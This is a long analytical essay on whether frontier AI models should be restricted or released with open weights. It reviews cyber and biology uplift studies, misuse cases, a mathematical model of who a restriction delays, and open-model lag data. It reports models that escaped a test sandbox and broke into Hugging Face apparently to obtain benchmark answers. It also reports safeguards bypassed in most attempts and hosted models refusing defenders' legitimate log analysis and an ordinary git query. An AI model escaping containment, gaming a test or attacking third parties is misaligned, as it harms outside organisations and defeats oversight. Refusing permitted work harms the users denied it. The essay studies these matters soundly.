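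This trial does not refute the case reports. Its participants were volunteers using 2025 models for set exercises, whereas the attackers had chosen crime or espionage, could practise for months, and often ran several AI agents at once. The models also refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, so the trial may understate what a model without safeguards could do.

Mythos Preview was a large step beyond the models in that trial. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person about twenty hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had finished it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in six of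 ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how Mythos Preview would fare against a well-protected one.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, comes closest to estimating marginal risk. The group combined about fifteen hacking tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. These tests mostly measure skill at writing exploits for known flaws.

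The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching. A security start-up claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

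On this evidence, withholding help with exploits was easier to justify than withholding help with finding flaws. But the two are hard to separate. Epoch AI points out that a model good at writing exploits can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves defenders a lot of work.

### Biology

Models have beaten experts at written biology problems since early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). They can also help beginners considerably. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compared non-experts who used frontier models with others who had only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment.

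Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and allowed up to thirteen hours for the longest. Novices who could use mid-2025 models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.16 times as accurate as those who could not. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available, although the experts had no AI and only fifteen to thirty minutes per question. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards.

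The laboratory results were very different. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks in summer 2025. The participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus without an instructor or written protocol. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers do not explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

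So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further through most procedures, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models available that summer therefore probably gave novices a modest benefit, and are unlikely to have given them a huge one.

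Those models are now well over a year old, and novices may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training could gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Developers have also acted on less realistic tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 gave a 2.53-fold uplift. Zhang and colleagues say that such trials by Anthropic contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on that model.

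Few biology studies measure marginal risk directly, since most compare a model with the internet and not with other models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception. In November, before releasing Beam, the company tested whether it helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. But the trial doesn't rule out a danger, because the sample was small, one participant's result was far out of line with the rest, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

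Some evidence comes from real use. Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that might support biological weapons. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research, planned for a military institute, on altering the chikungunya virus. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised their location. The operator returned within days of being banned, and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on avian influenza, but the safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave mainly clerical help.

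Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm. It designed its classifiers to stop novices looking for help with known weapons, not scientists like these. Two of the five projects, on venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unblocked because the same work could produce medicines. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biology help only to vetted users. That follows if it cannot tell from a request what someone intends. But a vetting scheme would then have to judge people by their institutions, and several of these scientists had state backing.

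Researchers use forecasts to estimate how this evidence bears on the risk of a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Even a small probability of a pandemic is worth a lot of effort to avoid. But forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group in the 2025 trial to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share.

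### Images and fraud

Making and sharing sexual images of people without their consent is itself harmful, so assessing this misuse doesn't require predicting later harm. In early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. X first limited image requests on the network to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.

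Unlike the restrictions on hacking and biology, those on Grok's image editing followed harm to identifiable people. Tools for making the harmful pictures already existed, including offshoots of Stable Diffusion, so Grok added little new capability. But it removed nearly all the effort and put the pictures where the victim's acquaintances could see them, which added a large risk from opportunistic misusers. Charging for access was a poor response because subscribers could still do the same harm. Blocking the harmful edits was better, and X could attempt it because Grok is a hosted model.

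Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, warn of a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. In one of their examples, OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Mocking a president is among the oldest ways of contesting power, so a filter that blocks it along with abuse limits citizens' ability to challenge those in power.

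Fraud depends even less on frontier capability. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than twenty dating apps and run the characters on them, while advertising its service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep the conversations going. An image-editing model from another source supplied the portraits. The studio also hired real people for video calls to reassure suspicious users.

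Claude let this fraud run at scale, with about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Many cheaper models can write flirtatious messages, so restricting public access to the best models would have done little to help. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and individual conversations did not reveal the fraud. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies involved.

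### Why a release cannot be undone

Most of these responses depended on a host that could see what users were doing and cut them off. Nobody has that power over copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves, and nobody can recall those copies if the model proves more dangerous than expected.

AISI has found a way past the safeguards on every system it has tested, but those on hosted models can improve. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one hosted model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another released six months later. AISI has seen less progress with open-weight models, where users can cheaply remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair a weakness after release.

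Licence terms do not reliably prevent misuse of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade. It also notes that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it for their own work. A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI reports early evidence that this can work, but it is unclear how precisely developers can remove one kind of knowledge without damaging others.

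Developers therefore have to judge the danger before release, usually by comparing the model with those already available. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. It trained a version for malicious tasks, concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones, and released it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls this standard a moving target. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small, individually defensible steps could end at a level of danger that nobody would have approved at the start. Reflection's choice of Kimi K3 as the comparison for Beam fits this pattern.

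An irreversible release is a problem only if the model is dangerous. When developers are unsure whether it is, waiting has an advantage, because they can still publish the model later but cannot take it back once it is out. But permanence also benefits users. Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June, which nobody could have done to a model that users had already downloaded.

### Does wide access help attackers or defenders?

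Permanent release matters most where defence is slow, which is the core of Amodei's worry about biology. In the July post on open weights that Anthropic published, he argued that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to get Covid-19 vaccines into use quickly. If he is right, an attacker could finish long before the defender even if everyone had the same model.

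Covid is good evidence that defence is slow. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and AI can do little to speed up most of that. The claim that attack would be quick has weaker support. Nearly all the novices in the 2025 trial failed at the laboratory work, even though the organisers had given them a working laboratory and its supplies. Attackers also face slow physical steps. Amodei was talking about future models, which may shorten those steps, and he presented the asymmetry between attack and defence as a worry that still needed testing.

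The open-weights letter takes the opposite view. Amodei understood it as claiming that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The best evidence for this comes from software, where a defender can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of machines. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that, with enough effort, a defender could in theory remove every flaw. Many people can also search for flaws at the same time, and curl's experience suggests that widely available tools had already found most of the flaws in its code that Mythos could find.

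Defenders got their most impressive results through Project Glasswing, while the public had no access to the model. That supports giving defenders early access more than it supports wide access. Epoch AI expected that if everyone had Mythos-class capabilities, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. AISI similarly argues that safeguards on the best models can give defenders an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare before a capability becomes cheap and common.

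The letter's argument is therefore much stronger for software than for biology. A volunteer who maintains a code library can use a better model as soon as it is available, but someone at home with an equally good biology model cannot run a vaccine trial. The mandatory tests that Amodei wants can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how fast a country would produce and distribute a vaccine.

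## Whom does a restriction delay, and for how long?

Restricting a model delays only people who cannot get something comparable elsewhere. A spy agency may be able to steal the weights, whereas a volunteer who maintains a code library has to wait until somebody publishes a similar model. If the agency obtains the model first, the restriction has delayed the volunteer longer than its intended target. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Its inputs are assumptions, not measurements, but it shows which facts would determine whether a restriction is worth having.

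### Commey's model

The model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic misusers and defenders. The defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect software. They can also look for substitutes, but they usually have less money and fewer ways to get them than the sophisticated adversaries do.

Each group i finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λ_i per year. The average wait is therefore 1/λ_i years, and a group that has searched for a year without success can still expect to wait that long. λ_i is the sum of the rates for every route open to the group, including theft, leaks, distillation, access through a middleman, a foreign release, and building its own model. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. A model might replace the restricted one for finding software flaws but not for running a whole intrusion.

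Having a capability this year matters more than having it in ten years' time, so the model discounts later access at a rate ρ. A group's total discounted access under a restriction comes to:

λ_i / (ρ(λ_i + ρ))

For illustration, Commey sets ρ at 0.35, the rate for sophisticated adversaries (λ_S) at 0.95 and the rate for defenders (λ_D) at 0.70. Someone who had the model from the start would get 1/ρ, or about 2.86, discounted years of access. Under the restriction, sophisticated adversaries get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90. The expression always rises with λ_i, so a restriction favours sophisticated adversaries over defenders exactly when λ_S exceeds λ_D.

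A government is more likely to ask what a release would change by some particular date. After t years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is exp(−λ_i·t). Releasing the model gives it to them anyway, so the release adds this much to the group's expected capability:

q_i·exp(−λ_i·t)

Here q_i is how useful the model is to that group. The table shows the result for one year, with the model equally useful to every group (q_i = 1).

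| Group | Rate per year | Average wait under restriction | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | About 13 months | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | About 17 months | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | Close to 0 | No foreseeable end | Close to 0 | Nearly 1 |

### Why this does not settle the case for release

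On these numbers, release helps opportunistic misusers most, because they had nothing before. It helps defenders less, but still more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, as opponents of restriction would hope.

Commey multiplies each group's gain in capability by the good or harm the group does per unit, then adds a penalty because released weights can never be recalled. The attackers gain 1.39 units in total and the defenders 0.50. If both kinds of attacker do equal harm per unit, release does more good than harm only when a unit prevents at least 2.8 times as much harm in defence as it causes in attack. That ratio is plausible for software but very hard to believe for pathogens.

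Release can also help adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. This might describe a capability that large security companies can easily buy or build but that criminals struggle to obtain. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, yet release still helps adversaries slightly more because the model is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders.

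Restriction looks weakest against an adversary who already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one doesn't hinder that adversary and may deprive defenders of a tool. In that case, restriction is justified only if it stops opportunistic misuse or avoids some permanent loss.

### Which release policy does best?

Commey compared four policies by overall welfare, which is the benefit of access minus the harm, with an extra penalty for irreversible losses. The comparison covered 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, such as substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of defenders.

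| Policy | How it works | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Anyone can download the model at once, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders get the model early, then everyone can download it | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | The model stays hosted or gated | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Anyone can download the model at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

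The shares only count combinations within ranges that Commey chose, and nobody knows how likely any combination is. Commey therefore warns against reading the top row as a 44% chance that open release is right. Narrower ranges cut the share for controlled access to 7.7%. Wider ones raise it to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

The changes in these shares are more informative than their size. Controlled access does best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. The speed of sophisticated adversaries matters less. Controlled access does best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. The common objection that determined attackers will get the capability anyway is therefore relevant, but the number of casual misusers may matter more.

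Two other inputs, the ones critics of restriction care about, affect the result about as much. One is the general benefit of wide access, which for Commey includes privacy, local control and the ability to audit a model. When that benefit is large, the share for controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. The other is the risk of something going badly wrong with a controlled system, such as a government capturing it for political ends. Citizens' counter-power could enter the model only through these two inputs, and neither is based on an estimate.

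### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers have measured how long an open-weight model takes to match what a closed model could already do, but nobody has measured how quickly spies or volunteers find substitutes, which is harder to measure.

The most careful figures are for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

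AISI gave each model seventy short tasks, such as finding a security flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Eight of the tasks would normally require someone with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, including the 32-step company network it had used to test Mythos Preview. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and a model may stall because of poor long-range planning rather than weak hacking.

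The range makes DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, look more capable than it is. It matched a closed model released five months earlier on the short tasks, but on the company network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then.

The open models were much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These are advertised prices, and AISI used other hosts for the open models, so real costs may differ. For an opportunistic misuser, or a charity, the lower price may matter as much as the shorter delay.

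CAISI, the American testing body, independently found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6. It found GLM-5.2's overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so the gap in overall ability was about six months.

AISI warned that its figures could not predict how soon open models would repeat the leap that closed models made in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The next result, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggested a longer wait. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the company network test on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models averaged twenty successes.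 The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability over long operations, and less to basic knowledge of security.

Then GLM-5.3 came out in August and closed most of the gap. It scores 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These figures come from Barry's October analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best closed models had reached 171 by then, and the lag in the title is the time since closed models scored about as well as GLM-5.3. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

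The two studies measure the gap from different dates, so their figures don't show that it had widened again since July. AISI counted back from the day each open model came out, while Epoch AI counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 appeared. Under Epoch AI's method, the gap grows by a day every day until the next open release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability, both at release and at a later date. The lag at release is the number of days between a public closed model first scoring at least as well on a common index and the open model's weights coming out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in early November and 93 days behind by December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on its release on December 1.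 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical gap at about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. All these figures exclude models that companies have not released, so the gap between what the public can use and what a laboratory's own staff can use is larger.

An average gap also hides differences between tasks, so a short gap in general ability doesn't guarantee a short one in hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the developer's announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a set of command-line tasks, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, but only 31.5% on rebuilding entire programs, where a commercial rival scored 65.0%. Moonshot AI, the developer, also removed cybersecurity data from parts of the training before publishing the weights, and the model's score on the company's own test of writing exploits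 fell from 90.5% to 81.0%.

### Does a head start for defenders work?

These gaps set a rough limit on defender-first windows. A window succeeds only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute, and before the scheduled public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of success as:

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

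Suppose that, on average, defenders take two years to deploy (μ of 0.5) and adversaries take three months to find a substitute (λ_S of 4). A one-year window then succeeds only about 11% of the time. Lengthening it hardly helps, because even an endless window would succeed about 11% of the time.

The outlook is much better under Commey's standard assumptions, in which defenders deploy in just under five months and adversaries take about a year. The same formula then gives about a 70% chance for a one-year window, 55% for a five-month window and 9% for a two-week window. Judging whether a window is long enough therefore requires knowing how fast the defenders work.

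Project Glasswing gave its members a head start of a little under five months, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the release of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, treat that release as the end of the head start. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores broadly support their view. Some adversaries may have secretly found a substitute for Mythos Preview sooner.

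Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, by two weeks, because of the model's skill at exploiting flaws. The company spent the time on safety tests with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is very little time to repair the world's software, and the work on safeguards doesn't seem to have achieved much either. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

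The larger doubt about Glasswing is whether its members deployed their repairs in time. A flaw stays open until the repair reaches users, and a published repair can help attackers find the flaw in the meantime. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on Firefox, whose developers publish repairs to its code before they ship them to its 200 million users. GLM-5.3 used the published repairs to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent versions of the browser. An attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer cost about $1,000 in computing.

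The time in the formula therefore runs until users have the update, which may be long after a programmer has written it. Commey suggests ending a window when milestones are met, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of on a set date. That would be an improvement, but the window could last indefinitely if defenders are slow to get ready. A company that profits from exclusivity would also have a reason to say they aren't ready.

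Citizens can benefit from a restricted-access window without using the model, because the software repaired during it also runs on their phones. Those repairs might protect them from spyware better than access to the model would, but they don't help someone who wants to use the model to investigate a ministry.

### What it takes to run the largest open models

Even after a developer publishes a model, many people cannot run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. AMD ran it on a single server with eight of its MI355X data-centre chips. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on sixteen Nvidia chips across two servers. According to Commey, the model's developer, Moonshot, recommends at least 64 such chips, presumably for an organisation with many users.

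Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size. It uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at each step, which saves computation, but the machine must still store the rest. 问舟 (2026) calculates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that even a heavily compressed copy would need about 1.4 terabytes, which practically rules out a home computer with consumer graphics cards.

A university or a large newspaper could perhaps buy or borrow the hardware, but a tenants' association could not. One compromise would be to run a much smaller model. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, but it dates from August 2025 and is far less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

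Or the association could pay another company to run the large model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a quarter of what Anthropic charged for its newest models in November. At that price, money is no longer much of a barrier, but the association loses the privacy of running the model itself. It still has an advantage over using a closed model, because if a host cuts it off, it can switch to another company that runs the same weights.

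### How long do citizens wait?

Commey's model has no separate group for citizens who want to check a government or a firm. The results below come from extending the model to include one, so they are not Commey's.

Citizens do not steal weights, and few of them can distil or train a model. If they can't get approval for a restricted capability, they usually have to wait for an open release. Suppose one arrives after five and a half months on average, the middle of AISI's range for hacking, or a rate of about 2.2 per year. Suppose also that Commey's rates for adversaries and defenders cover only their private routes, so the open-release rate is added to each. The last two columns repeat the earlier one-year calculation.

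| Group | Average wait if open releases continue | Average wait if they stop | Capability added by immediate release, if they continue | Capability added by immediate release, if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 3.8 months | 12.6 months | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 4.2 months | 17 months | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Citizens | 5.5 months | No foreseeable end | 0.11 | Nearly 1 |
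| Opportunistic misusers | 5.5 months | No foreseeable end | 0.11 | Nearly 1 |

While open-weight releases continue, citizens get a restricted capability less than two months after sophisticated adversaries, on average. If those releases stop, the adversaries still get it in about a year, but citizens may never get it. The critics' fear that restriction mainly affects the public is therefore much more justified for a world without open weights than for 2026.

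The last two rows are identical because ordinary citizens and casual criminals have the same routes to a model. A restriction that delays an amateur extortionist by six months also delays a tenants' association by six months. Neither defenders nor critics of restriction can therefore claim that it delays one group longer than the other. Only vetting users or screening their requests could treat the two groups differently.

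The figures are rough. Commey cautions that the gap between two release dates is not the same as the time a particular group needs to obtain and use a substitute. The gap probably understates the delay for citizens, who also need hardware or a host, and somebody who knows how to use the model. The delay starts again with every new closed model, so citizens who depend on open weights are always some months behind. Mozilla calculates that with a gap of 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

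For most purposes the wait is shorter, because developers restrict particular skills and sell the rest. The public waited only nine weeks for Fable 5, which could search forty thousand pages of council records. The longer delay affects people who need the capabilities that safeguards block, or who need to keep their requests private. Anthropic's pause on new releases could lengthen the wait for hosted models too.

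Open releases could also stop in only some countries. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. China's draft export controls still threaten open releases, and the best open models are Chinese. If the Chinese models disappeared, people would fall back on American ones such as Ergo, and by Raschka's measure their lag behind the frontier would grow from roughly three months to six. If every country stopped, existing copies would keep working, but their users would fall further behind with each new closed model.

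How long citizens wait may depend on copying done by others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If he is right, a well-funded company copied a closed model and then released the result to everyone. Stopping distillation would slow both that company and everyone who downloads its work.

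Open releases might continue but leave out what a particular group needs. Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data is a mild example, since the model kept most of its skill. If other developers removed more, someone investigating spyware could download a new model every few months and still be waiting for one that can help with that work.

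## What do citizens and independent defenders lose?

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that offers AI models and datasets for anyone to download. The hosted models its staff first tried would not help them investigate. This is the clearest case so far of safeguards hindering a defender. There is much less evidence about ordinary citizens, and most of what they might ask AI to do to check the powerful falls outside the restricted areas.

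### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began as a test in which OpenAI ran several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes the benchmark as 898 tasks that require a model to turn real software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that guard its public products.

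The test machines could reach the outside world only through a server that fetched software packages. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in this server, used it to get onto the internet, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

The models took over a computer that a customer of another firm had left open to the public, and used it as a base. They then got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset, which ran their code when the company's servers processed it. Over a weekend they collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Most achieved nothing. The models reached only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected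 with the test.

Hugging Face's AI system for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had touched, staff had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models on other companies' servers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Attack logs contain real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

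The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai had released the month before, and ran it on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials at risk and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. That estimate compares working with AI to working without it, so it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would have compared with an unblocked Fable. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs from going to another company. Some press accounts credit GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack as well, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis.

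By July 21, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models for security work. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, therefore also decided when Hugging Face could use them to defend itself.

### What the case proves

The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can stop legitimate defenders in the middle of an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that defenders need the best model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking but good enough for this job. Hugging Face mainly needed a capable model that nobody else could filter, and it had one because a Chinese company had just published the weights.

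Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the American models it had already tried. An American open-weight model might have worked instead, though probably less well.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks concluded there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. That is hard to dispute for reading logs, because a refusal protects nobody if a free model will do the same work. His conclusion doesn't follow for writing exploits, where the best closed models were still well ahead of any open one that July.

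Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson. It advised defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an incident, but said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, telling Forlini that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission". His point could be right even though his business is built around open models.

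None of this is strong evidence about ordinary citizens. Hugging Face had security staff, detailed logs and the servers to run a very large model. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to self-hosting published four days after the disclosure, is addressed to enterprise security teams.

Hugging Face did, however, investigate damage done by a much larger firm, which is what critics of restriction want citizens to be able to do. It disclosed the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the following weekend. Hugging Face wrote a 23-page technical report with some help from OpenAI, whose own update was seven bullet points. If Hugging Face had depended on OpenAI for the facts, the public would probably have learned less, and later.

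Knowing what happened did not settle who should be held responsible. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A prosecutor would probably struggle to show intent, since OpenAI had not meant its models to attack anyone, and a better model would not make intent easier to prove.

Individuals run into the same safeguards with much smaller requests. Fable 5 handed Willison's article about the attack to a weaker model instead of proofreading it. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April about new configuration options in git, a tool programmers use to track changes, and getting an error message with a link to an application form. Willison lost very little, because a weaker model can proofread an article well. Helton's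 request, as described, was just as ordinary, but Claude Code blocked it outright.

### The security professionals' letter

Defenders had already protested a month earlier. On June 14, two days after the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, security professionals published an open letter, organised by former Facebook head of security Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the directive. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over forty signers that evening, and two days later Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150. When the letter had 126 signers, SC Media found that they included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

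The signers argued that the directive had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Officials were alarmed that the models could write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw. Attackers can build on these demonstrations, but security teams also use them to understand and repair flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts in them supported defensive work. The signers wanted any future rules to be based on scientific evidence, made democratically and enforced transparently.

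Like Anthropic, they said that other available models could do the same thing. This is a good argument that the directive protected nobody, but it weakens the claim that defenders lost something important. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, complained that the letter contradicted itself and noted that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) partly answers the second complaint by reporting that Anthropic had been planning to give more businesses access.

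The signers could still be right on both points if Fable was better at the rest of a defender's job, which is plausible for a newer model. To show how much harm the suspension did, someone would have to count the flaws that went unrepaired during those weeks.

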